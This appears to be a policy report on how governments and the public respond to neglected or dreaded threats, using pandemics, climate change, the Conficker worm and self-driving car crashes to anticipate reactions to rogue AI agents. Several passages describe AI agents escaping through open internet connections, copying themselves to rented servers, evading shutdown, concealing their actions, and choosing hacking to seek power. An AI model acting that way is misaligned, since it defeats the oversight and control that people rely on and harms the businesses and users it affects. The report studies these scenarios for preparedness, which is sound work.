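COVID-19 was not yet widely feared in Britain in February 2020. The COVID inquiry found that governments had failed to appreciate how large or urgent the danger was, as Ben Ireland (2025) reported in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. Once hospitals in northern Italy began to fill, fear spread quickly and drastic measures followed within weeks. The early delay shows that fear can come too late, not that it has no effect. Some later measures were misdirected. Many councils kept playgrounds closed, and businesses went on disinfecting surfaces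 long after researchers had found that the virus spread mainly through indoor air.

Preparedness funding is a better test, because by 2021 the danger of pandemics was clear. Congress had approved about $4.6 trillion for the emergency and its economic effects, more than 6,000 times the annual preparedness grant for 2020. In March 2022 President Joe Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding, but donors pledged only about $2 billion in the first two years of a new Pandemic Fund. In August 2025 the US government cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest in 2020.

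### Climate change and the price of action

Climate change has worried people for much longer. In most Gallup polls since 1989, a majority of Americans have said they worry about it a great deal or a fair amount. Governments signed the first United Nations climate treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 65% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, asked why Americans had supported costly measures against terrorism but not against climate change. He answered that people compare costs and benefits intuitively, and that vivid examples, outrage and short-sightedness distort the comparison. After the 2001 attacks, Americans could easily picture another attack and whom to blame for it. The benefits of cutting emissions seemed distant, and many of them would go to people in other countries.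 Sunstein predicted that Americans would support strong action on climate change only if it became cheap or if new information, such as news of a dramatic incident, convinced them that they had much to gain soon.

Polls on willingness to pay fit this account. In surveys by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago, 52% of Americans in 2021 said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their energy bills to combat climate change. By 2023 the figure was 38%, although about three-quarters of Americans accepted that the climate was changing. People in other countries seem more willing. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre et al., 2024) found that 69% of people across 125 countries said they would give 1% of their income each month. But they guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would do the same, and people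 who expect few others to contribute have less reason to contribute themselves or to demand a law.

In 2018, 57% of voters in Washington State rejected a carbon fee that would have started at $15 a ton. Oil companies funded most of the campaign against it, which cost about $31 million. The legislature passed a different carbon-pricing law in 2021, and when opponents tried to repeal it in 2024, 62% of voters chose to keep it. Some of them may not have wanted to lose the projects it already paid for.

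The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each additional tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, which would make cutting emissions worthwhile wherever it costs less than that. The estimate depends heavily on the weight given to future generations, and the government had previously used $51. More than two-thirds of the world's emissions face no carbon price, and subsidies and regulations fill only part of the gap, so the world is very probably missing many reductions that would be worth their cost.

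Of Sunstein's two conditions for American support of climate action, low cost has mattered more since 2007 than new evidence that Americans would benefit soon. Hurricanes and wildfires have not led Congress to tax carbon, but the cost of electricity from large solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and countries built them even where the public worried little about the climate.

### The Conficker worm

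Conficker is the closest precedent for a rogue agent that copies itself. It was a worm, a program that spreads between computers without help from a user. It first appeared on 21 November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited. In January 2009 about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

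Every day, infected computers used a formula to generate 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could take command by registering just one of them, so defenders had to control all 250. Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a coalition to do this, which they announced on 12 February 2009. The author then released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains, starting on 1 April. The coalition had less than three weeks to prepare, but it persuaded administrators around the world to help and blocked the addresses.

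In March the coalition made two mistakes that let the author update the worm on nearly a million computers. The new version could also pass instructions directly between infected machines, and in April the author used this to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report that close to a million people bought it, at $50 to $100 each. Some experts had feared attacks on hospitals, banks or the internet itself, but nobody used the worm for these.

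Most of the public alarm was about 1 April. The American television programme *60 Minutes* ran a segment on the threat, and newspapers speculated about an attack. Coalition members did not expect one that day and worried that the anticlimax would make their work harder. Nothing happened, and the media lost interest. A year after its release, the worm was still on between 5 million and 13 million computers. The coalition regarded not cleaning those computers as its biggest failure.

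Asghari and colleagues tracked the clean-up in 62 countries, using records of infected machines trying to contact the blocked addresses. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, long after the alarm had faded. They then fell by a median of 37% a year. At that rate, a 99% reduction takes ten years. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Germany, Japan, Australia and several other countries had set up national programmes to help internet providers notify customers and remove malware, but they cleaned up no faster than the rest. With so few such countries, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

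Internet providers paid to contact customers, who often ignored the warnings or soon caught Conficker again. Some providers may have decided that a worm cut off from its author was not worth the trouble. But the infected machines were vulnerable to other attacks. Asghari and colleagues found Conficker at 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a program that stole banking details. The true overlap may be smaller, because several computers can share an address and one computer can change addresses. A daily comparison put it at 6%.

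Blocking the addresses contained Conficker effectively, which removed much of the reason to remove the worm from the machines it had infected. That was tolerable because Conficker could do little without orders. A rogue agent that makes its own plans would remain dangerous after defenders cut it off from its original operator, so a million leftover copies would be a much more serious problem.

### Why voters reward relief more than preparation

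Governments have little political reason to prepare for disasters if voters do not reward them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters do, using results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and records of federal disaster spending and storm, flood, fire and earthquake damage in the country's roughly 3,100 counties. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so that a county that always voted Republican or always flooded would not distort the results.

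Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes for the president's party. They measured spending as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person, and each one-unit increase in relief on this scale added 0.454 percentage points to the party's vote share. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore added 0.454 × ln(11/2), or about 0.77 points. Each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

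Spending on preparedness won no votes. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the margin of error rules out a reward even a sixth as large as the reward for the same amount of relief spending. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term did no better, so credit going to the next president doesn't fully explain the result.

Yet preparedness was good value. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in four years. Healy and Malhotra estimated the total return at about $15, after discounting later benefits by 4% a year and assuming that the preparations lost 6% of their value annually. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average for projects the government chose to fund. The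 next project would probably return less, but it would have to return far less for further spending to be wasteful.

According to the under-response thesis, this kind of neglect occurs because people can't see harm that was prevented. The study also found that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, which suggests another cause. Grants to clear debris and repair public buildings won no votes, although people could see the results. Containing a rogue agent also benefits everyone at once, so a government might earn little gratitude for it even if people knew it had worked, and could win more votes by compensating businesses for an outage than by preventing one.

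Later research is more encouraging about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparation. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research suggesting that opposition comes from misunderstanding the benefits, and that people who have lived through disasters are no keener on prevention than anyone else. Both can be consistent with the election results, because people may favour preparedness in surveys but vote on issues that are more salient to them.

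Fear of one threat can also reduce protection against another. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, apparently because the government had turned its attention to terrorism. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,000 people.

### Why governments neglect problems and then lurch

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain how the same government can both under-respond and over-respond. They argue that leaders can deal with only a few problems at a time. A warning about anything else gets little response, partly because changing a policy requires agreement from many people who are content with the existing one. The neglected problem grows until a disaster or a campaign forces it onto the agenda, and the government then makes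 a large change all at once.

Their main evidence comes from US federal budgets since 1947. If officials adjusted spending smoothly in response to many separate signals, the annual changes would roughly follow a bell curve. The actual changes included far more tiny and enormous ones than a bell curve predicts, and fewer moderate ones. This pattern fits the theory, but it can't show whether the enormous changes went too far. A sudden tripling of a budget may only make up for years of neglect. Some problems, such as wars and pandemics, also arrive suddenly, so even a proportionate response would be abrupt.

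In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem fades. The problem exists for some time before a dramatic event makes the public notice it. People become alarmed but confident that it can be solved. They then realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and interest declines until another issue replaces it. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when the problem hurts only a minority, the arrangements that cause it benefit many others, and it stops being exciting. He expected concern about pollution to last longer than most, partly because people could blame it on a small group of villains.

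Pandemic funding roughly followed this cycle, but security spending in the United States kept growing after 2001 even as fear declined. Downs noted that agencies created during the period of enthusiasm often outlast it, so a response may be more likely to last if it creates an organisation than if it only funds a temporary programme.

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued in a series of articles since 2012 that disproportionate policies are sometimes deliberate. A leader may choose an excessive response to show resolve, reassure the public or deter an enemy, or a weak one to avoid panic, gain time or leave a rival to take the blame. In March 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked to play down the coronavirus because he did not want to create a panic. His remark is good evidence that he played down the threat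 deliberately, but it does not prove that the policies were weak on purpose.

Better information could correct an official who has misjudged the danger from a rogue agent, but it would not change the mind of one who understands the danger and expects to gain from ignoring or exaggerating it. The theory that leaders knowingly choose disproportionate policies is hard to test, because they seldom admit to doing so.

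### Which cases people remember

The year-2000 computer problem shows how hard it is, even after the event, to judge whether a response was too strong or too weak. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the scare had been a hoax.

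January 2000 would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or the alarm had been false, so systems that nobody had repaired provide better evidence. In Sheffield, England, the date change made a hospital computer miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, so the fault was real and could hurt people. But the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small organisations that had done little also had few problems, and that it would have been cheaper to fix many systems after they failed. Some of those countries relied less on computers or used software that its makers had already repaired. Repairing power stations and banks was probably justified, but checking every office machine probably wasn't.

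The US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 is famous as a panic, but it may also have been a sensible gamble. After a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu in February, President Gerald Ford announced a plan in March to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December because about 450 people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. No pandemic came, but in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg found that experts had privately put the chance of one at between 2% and 20%.

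A 2% chance of a pandemic like that of 1957, which by the estimates of the time killed about 70,000 Americans, represents 1,400 expected deaths. A vaccine that prevented half of them would save 700 lives in expectation. Congress provided $135 million, or less than $200,000 per life saved, which is cheap. The government's mistake was to treat producing the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. It could have made the vaccine and stored it until a second outbreak appeared.

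People's memory of past threats is biased in a predictable way. Suppose there are 100 threats, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A government acts against 50 of them, chosen at random, and its measures always work. It ignores the other 50, and five become disasters. Historians will find 50 expensive responses to threats that came to nothing and five cases of fatal neglect, while everyone forgets the other 45. But all 100 threats carried the same risk when officials decided whether to act. If acting was worth the cost, it was worth it for all 100, including the 50 where the response later looked like panic.

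Counting well-known examples cannot show whether over-response or under-response is more common, because the examples are well known partly for being seen as errors. Critics consider the responses to terrorism, nuclear power and child abduction overreactions, while pandemics and climate change are known as failures to act. A fair sample would start from warnings, such as every threat above a certain level on a national risk register in a given year, and would include threats that came to nothing or received a reasonable response. Researchers would record how likely and how harmful experts at the time thought each threat was, which measures were available and what each would cost. People who did not know the outcome would then judge each response at several dates, since the response to COVID-19 was too weak in February 2020 and in some respects misdirected a year later. No such study seems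 to exist for dreaded technologies.

### What the stronger responses had in common

Comparing these cases can only suggest explanations, because they are not a fair sample. Four features help distinguish the threats that met strong responses from those that met weak ones.

| Case | Identifiable deaths | Clear culprit | Who bore the cost | Measure ready to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 2001 | About 3,000 | Al-Qaeda | Taxpayers and travellers, a little each | Screening and guards |
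| Child abduction | A few famous cases | Kidnappers | Registered offenders, who had few defenders | Alerts and registers |
| German reactors, 2011 | None in Germany | Reactor owners | Mostly people who did not notice | An earlier phase-out plan |
| COVID-19, February 2020 | Few outside China | None who could be stopped | Almost everyone at once | No vaccine and few tests |
| Climate change | Hard to attribute | Nearly everyone | Fossil-fuel companies and energy users | Carbon taxes, but few cheap substitutes until recently |
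| Conficker | None | Unknown author | Internet providers and computer owners | Blocking addresses, but no easy way to clean machines |

Six cases cannot show which feature matters most, and the German phase-out shows that a strong response can happen without local deaths. Comparisons within a single case are more useful because the level of fear changes less. The Conficker coalition could block the worm's addresses by persuading administrators in more than 100 countries to help. It failed to clean the infected machines because millions of owners had to do that themselves, and most did not know their machines were infected. Likewise, one death from swine flu led to a national vaccination campaign in 1976, when manufacturers knew how to make the vaccine. In February 2020, thousands had died in China, but the strongest measure available was to close much of the economy.

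Responses also depended on who bore the burden. Carbon taxes were ready to use long before 2018, but oil companies had a great deal to lose from Washington's and could afford to campaign against it. A policy that hurts a few powerful companies can be politically impossible even if its total burden is much smaller than that of a policy spread thinly across many people, such as the airport queues after 2001, which met little resistance.

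A single incident involving rogue agents could bring out both patterns. An AI company can revoke stolen credentials within minutes, without the worldwide cooperation needed to block Conficker's addresses. Finding every copy of an agent on rented servers and home computers would be more like cleaning up Conficker, with the work and expense falling on businesses that might not believe they were infected. Shutting down a cloud region would concentrate losses on companies with the kind of lobbyists who oppose stricter rules, such as the AI bills that stalled in 2026. Even if the public were very frightened, the credentials might be revoked immediately but only some of the copies found, and the cloud region might not be shut down at all.

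## How people react when autonomous machines cause harm

A rogue agent chooses its own steps, whereas the Conficker worm followed a fixed formula. That autonomy might make people angrier about the harm a rogue agent causes and more willing to shut it down. The best evidence on this comes from self-driving cars, because they also act without moment-to-moment instructions and have killed people. Experimenters can describe the same crash to two groups and change only whether a human or the car was driving.

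### The same crash with a different driver

Peng Liu, a psychologist at Zhejiang University, and a colleague asked 325 Chinese participants to read a news report about a car that had killed a pedestrian while its driver shared control with a computer. In one version the driver caused the crash, and in the other the automated system did. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the data. On a ten-point scale, participants rated blame at 7.4 for the driver and 7.9 for the system and its manufacturer, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. They also felt worse when the system caused the crash, and Liu originally explained the extra blame as a result of this stronger emotion.

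According to *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, participants in this research also judged the automated crash more severe and less acceptable, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. This was true whether the victim was injured or killed. Liu's team warned regulators to expect over-reaction.

Chu and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 259 Chinese participants. In the scenario, a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian. Participants rated blame at 5.2 for a human driver and 6.7 for a fully automated vehicle and its manufacturer, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. This time they felt no worse about the machine's crash, so emotion can't explain the difference. The wording of the question might explain it, because in both experiments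 participants in the machine version rated the system and its manufacturer together, while those in the human version rated one driver. Some may have been blaming a company that could have tested its product better, rather than objecting to autonomy.

The bias against machines extends to judges. When 967 American trial judges considered identical accidents, they assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to one with a human driver.

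### When a person shares control

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) seems to contradict these results. The study uses stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who should correct the first one's mistakes, and either can be a human or a machine.

Participants mostly blamed whichever driver made the mistake, human or machine, but when both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. The difference in blame was about 17 points out of 100 in two online experiments, 11 points when participants read a realistic newspaper article, and less than 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine worried about public "under-reaction", because juries that blame the human driver may put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their cars.

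The main difference between the experiments is whether a human was also at fault. In Liu's stories only one party caused the crash, so participants who read about the machine had no careless driver to blame. Awad and Levine's figures support this explanation. A fully automated car that made a mistake scored 76 for blame, while the machine scored 60 when a human supervisor also failed to act and 49 when it was the backup for a human driver. Nationality is a less likely explanation, since American participants in an earlier experiment by César Hidalgo and colleagues also judged driverless cars more harshly than human drivers.

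In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin et al., 2021), 198 people read about crashes with a single driver, either human or machine, and blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that people also tend to hold the driver of a partly automated car responsible even when the automation fails too suddenly for the driver to take over. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) found that people held even the occupants of fully driverless cars responsible. Participants did not think the occupants controlled the car, but expected them to foresee what might happen if they used one.

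A newer study casts doubt on the idea that people judge machines differently from humans. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) presented 628 people with stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and being a machine made no difference. Chu and colleagues published later but collected their data in November 2023, so their paper is not evidence that the bias has persisted since then.

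### An AI that robs bank accounts

Unlike a car, which follows a route that a person chooses, a rogue agent may decide for itself what to do. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story much closer to the rogue-agent case, in which an AI takes money from people's bank accounts. About 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions, then gave the AI and its user separate blame ratings from 0 to 100.

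| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI seeks power and chooses hacking to get it | 73 | 49 |

People judged the AI much more harshly when it chose its own methods. Choosing its own goal as well made no further difference, although many people most fear an AI that steals money to gain power. Combined blame was slightly lower in the two versions with a more autonomous AI (about 123, compared with 134). These totals are only a rough guide because they add separate scales, and the user in the first version was a criminal. Still, autonomy seems to have shifted blame from the user to the AI without increasing the total.

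When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants saw the human as more of a cause than they had seen the AI in the same role. When the story also included the AI's developer, participants attributed less to the user but no less to the AI. So blaming an AI does not necessarily excuse its developer, contrary to what critics of the word "rogue" fear.

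None of these experiments measured whether people thought the machine should be switched off. People can blame an AI heavily and still want to keep it running, and in experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, portraying an AI as autonomous did not increase support for bans. The blame studies suggest that people would be more hostile to a rogue agent if no human had been careless than if it had escaped because an engineer left a connection open. The second case may be more common, since all the 2026 incidents that IST examined involved a route to the internet and missing safeguards.

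### One failure held against every system

The reaction to one agent could also spread to AI in general. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then judged how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to make mistakes.

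People who read about the algorithm rated the Kentucky algorithm 5.3 on a seven-point scale, while those who read about a person rated the other person 4.8. Similar experiments found gaps of about the same size in a nationally representative American sample and a group of technology workers. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the effect. In another experiment, people who read about a failed algorithm were also less willing to apply for disability benefits if an algorithm would calculate them.

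Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are all alike. When they told participants that different contractors had built the algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap almost disappeared. It also disappeared when a person was to make the final decision in the second state.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether deliberate wrongdoing by one assistant damages opinions of its whole group in the same way. In the story, an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, installs malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with about 720 people, the story worsened opinions of chatbot assistants and human assistants by similar amounts. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated how likely AIs and humans in general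 were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

After reading about sabotage by an AI named Ezal, people rated AIs in general 3.6 for how likely they were to behave badly, compared with 2.5 after a story in which Ezal did nothing wrong. When Ezal was human, the sabotage hardly changed the rating of humans in general (4.2 and 4.1). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it makes sense for one example to change people's view of AIs more, because they have much less experience of AIs than of humans. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people thought AIs were less likely to behave badly than humans.

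If people generalise from one faulty AI service to others, a proportionate response could become an excessive one. Suppose ten companies each run an AI service, and a fault in one of them is expected to cause $300 million of harm. Suspending that service would cost $100 million, and suspending all ten would cost $1 billion. If only one has the fault, suspending it is worthwhile, but suspending the other nine wastes $900 million. Suspending all ten is justified if they all have the fault, because the expected harm is then $3 billion.

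Whether generalising from one failure is a mistake depends on how much the systems share. State benefit algorithms built by different contractors may have little in common, but thousands of agents running on the same model are nearly identical, so a technique that makes one misbehave will probably work on the others. People would be right to distrust all of those agents after one incident, but would have weaker grounds for distrusting a hospital's scan-reading software. The experiments measured opinions only minutes after people read a story, so they can't show whether the wider distrust lasts.

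### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Regulators have so far distinguished between companies much more than these experiments would suggest. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Uber stopped its tests everywhere, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, but not its rivals'. Toyota paused its own tests for a while, but Waymo kept testing and launched a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December.

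The criminal case followed the pattern Awad and Levine found. Federal investigators concluded that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian, that Uber had switched off the vehicle's built-in emergency braking, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was negligent, so the outcome does not prove bias. Uber resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

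California's treatment of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was harsher. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. It said the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video.

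An earlier incident helps separate the reaction to the crash from the reaction to concealment. In August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The same department asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed. Two months later, another crash and apparent concealment led to a complete suspension. The comparison is imperfect because the injuries were worse in the second crash, but the later penalties were all for poor disclosure. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports, $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission for withholding information.

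These sums were tiny compared with the commercial damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

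Waymo kept operating in San Francisco throughout. In March 2024, just over four months after the Cruise suspension, California allowed it to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown had set fire to a Waymo car only weeks earlier, but public hostility did not stop the expansion.

Regulators have mostly dealt with faults in Waymo's robotaxis through investigations and recalls, which are usually software updates. Waymo issued recalls after two of its cars hit the same towed truck, after others ran into gates and chains, and, in December 2025, after some illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near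 a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash, and the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation but did not ground the fleet.

This restraint may well have been proportionate. Waymo's own analysis of 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 found about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads. If that is even roughly right, grounding the whole fleet would probably lead to more injuries, because its passengers would switch to cars with human drivers. The response to the school-bus problem is harder to excuse, because keeping the cars off certain roads for a few hours a day would have disrupted little of the service. Regulators seem to have avoided over-response by treating each company and fault separately, but they may have been too slow to impose small, specific restrictions.

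### How often the responsible organisation responds

Most AI incidents never reach a regulator with the power to suspend a permit. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm or near-harm involving AI, which held 962 incidents in March 2025. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports in which a responsible organisation acknowledges an incident, and 48 incidents had at least one tagged report.

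Most of the tags were misleading. Of 163 tagged reports, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest recorded replies to journalists or regulators, which often blamed somebody else, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians. The five included a Microsoft blog post about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages, and a report on a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. In these five statements, the organisations promised to improve but revealed almost nothing about what they had learned or would change.

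Incidents with an obvious culprit were less likely than others to draw a response. The same organisation had built and operated the system in 45% of all incidents, but only 33% of those with a tagged response. The culprit was unknown in 9% of all incidents, but 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, parents organised, police investigated and politicians called for new laws. Identifiable victims seem to have mattered more than an identifiable culprit, as they did in the child abduction cases.

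A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Richards and colleagues contrast Microsoft's blog post about Tay with the formal investigation it opened within a month in another case, where it had harmed an organisation. They treat this as tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individuals.

The database can't be used to measure how often organisations stay silent, because it relies on English-language news and a few prolific contributors, and an organisation may have responded without anyone submitting a report of the response. The study also didn't estimate how much harm each incident caused or what a better response would have cost, and many trivial incidents deserve no more than a quiet correction. The study is therefore better evidence of weak public accountability than of under-response in general. But regulators who rely on companies to report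 rogue agents voluntarily should expect to miss many cases.

### Why an agent is harder to ground

Participants in the blame experiments lost nothing by judging a machine harshly. Awad and Levine defend the use of hypothetical stories because the stories predict how people judge others better than they predict how people themselves behave. That defence is reasonable for blame, but someone asked about supporting a shutdown may depend on the service that would be lost, so their answer is partly a decision about their own life.

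Regulators also had an unusually easy task with robotaxis. Uber and Cruise each controlled fewer than a thousand cars, could order all of them off the road, and needed permission to put them back. Passengers could take an ordinary taxi instead. A rogue agent that has copied itself to rented servers can run without a permit, and suspending the company that trained it would not stop the copies.

The Cruise case gives AI companies a reason to disclose incidents quickly, but only if they expect somebody to find out. The crash happened on a city street, and officials learned about the dragging from another agency. When an agent breaks into a system, the only clear record may be in the AI company's own logs. An agent might also conceal what it did, and none of these experiments tested whether people would react to that as harshly as they do to a company's cover-up.

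## What polls show about fear of AI

Participants in the blame experiments reacted to invented accidents. In September 2026, two months after news of real rogue-agent incidents began to break, several American pollsters asked people about AI. Most respondents were worried, and large majorities wanted precautions. But people who worry about a danger may not vote on that basis, and people who support a safety rule may not accept its drawbacks. The polls are therefore much better evidence of worry and of support in principle than of how much people would sacrifice.

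### What worried Americans in September

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September. Its wording makes it easy to express concern, since someone who thinks the threat is remote can still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" pose it.

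In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% thought the risk was very small or zero (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Many worried Americans therefore think the odds are high, unlike people in the electric-shock experiment, who ignored the odds. However, "moderate" could mean 5% to one person and 50% to another.

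More people worry about humans misusing AI than about rogue agents. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% may still worry about agents, though. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Many people distrust those who would have to manage an AI emergency. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. During an incident, many people might therefore doubt both a company that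 said it had contained an agent and a president who said a shutdown was necessary.

### Before and after the July incidents

The incidents do not seem to have caused a sudden rise in fear, since most of the shift in opinion happened before anyone had heard of them. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 55%, from a sample of 1,397 adults. In September it was 53%, a change well within sampling error.

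But an agent that breaks into a software company hardly affects most people's day-to-day lives, so this question could easily miss a new fear of rogue agents. The question about human survival would be a better test, but Quinnipiac reported no equivalent figure in March.

Other measures did rise. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults on 17–20 September, in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March, but it was only three points above August's, a difference equal to the poll's margin of error. August is also a poor baseline for the July incidents because it came after them. Between the August and September polls, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.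 Some 69% of respondents had followed news of those calls.

Opposition to having an AI data centre built nearby grew from 65% in March to 72% in September in Quinnipiac's polls. That is more than sampling error would usually produce, but people may have had reasons other than fear of AI. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned over the year about AI's effect on the environment.

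Opinion on the speed of AI development looks much the same before and after. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in late September. These pollsters worded their questions differently, so small differences between their figures mean nothing. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so the AP-NORC figure is not evidence of a jump.

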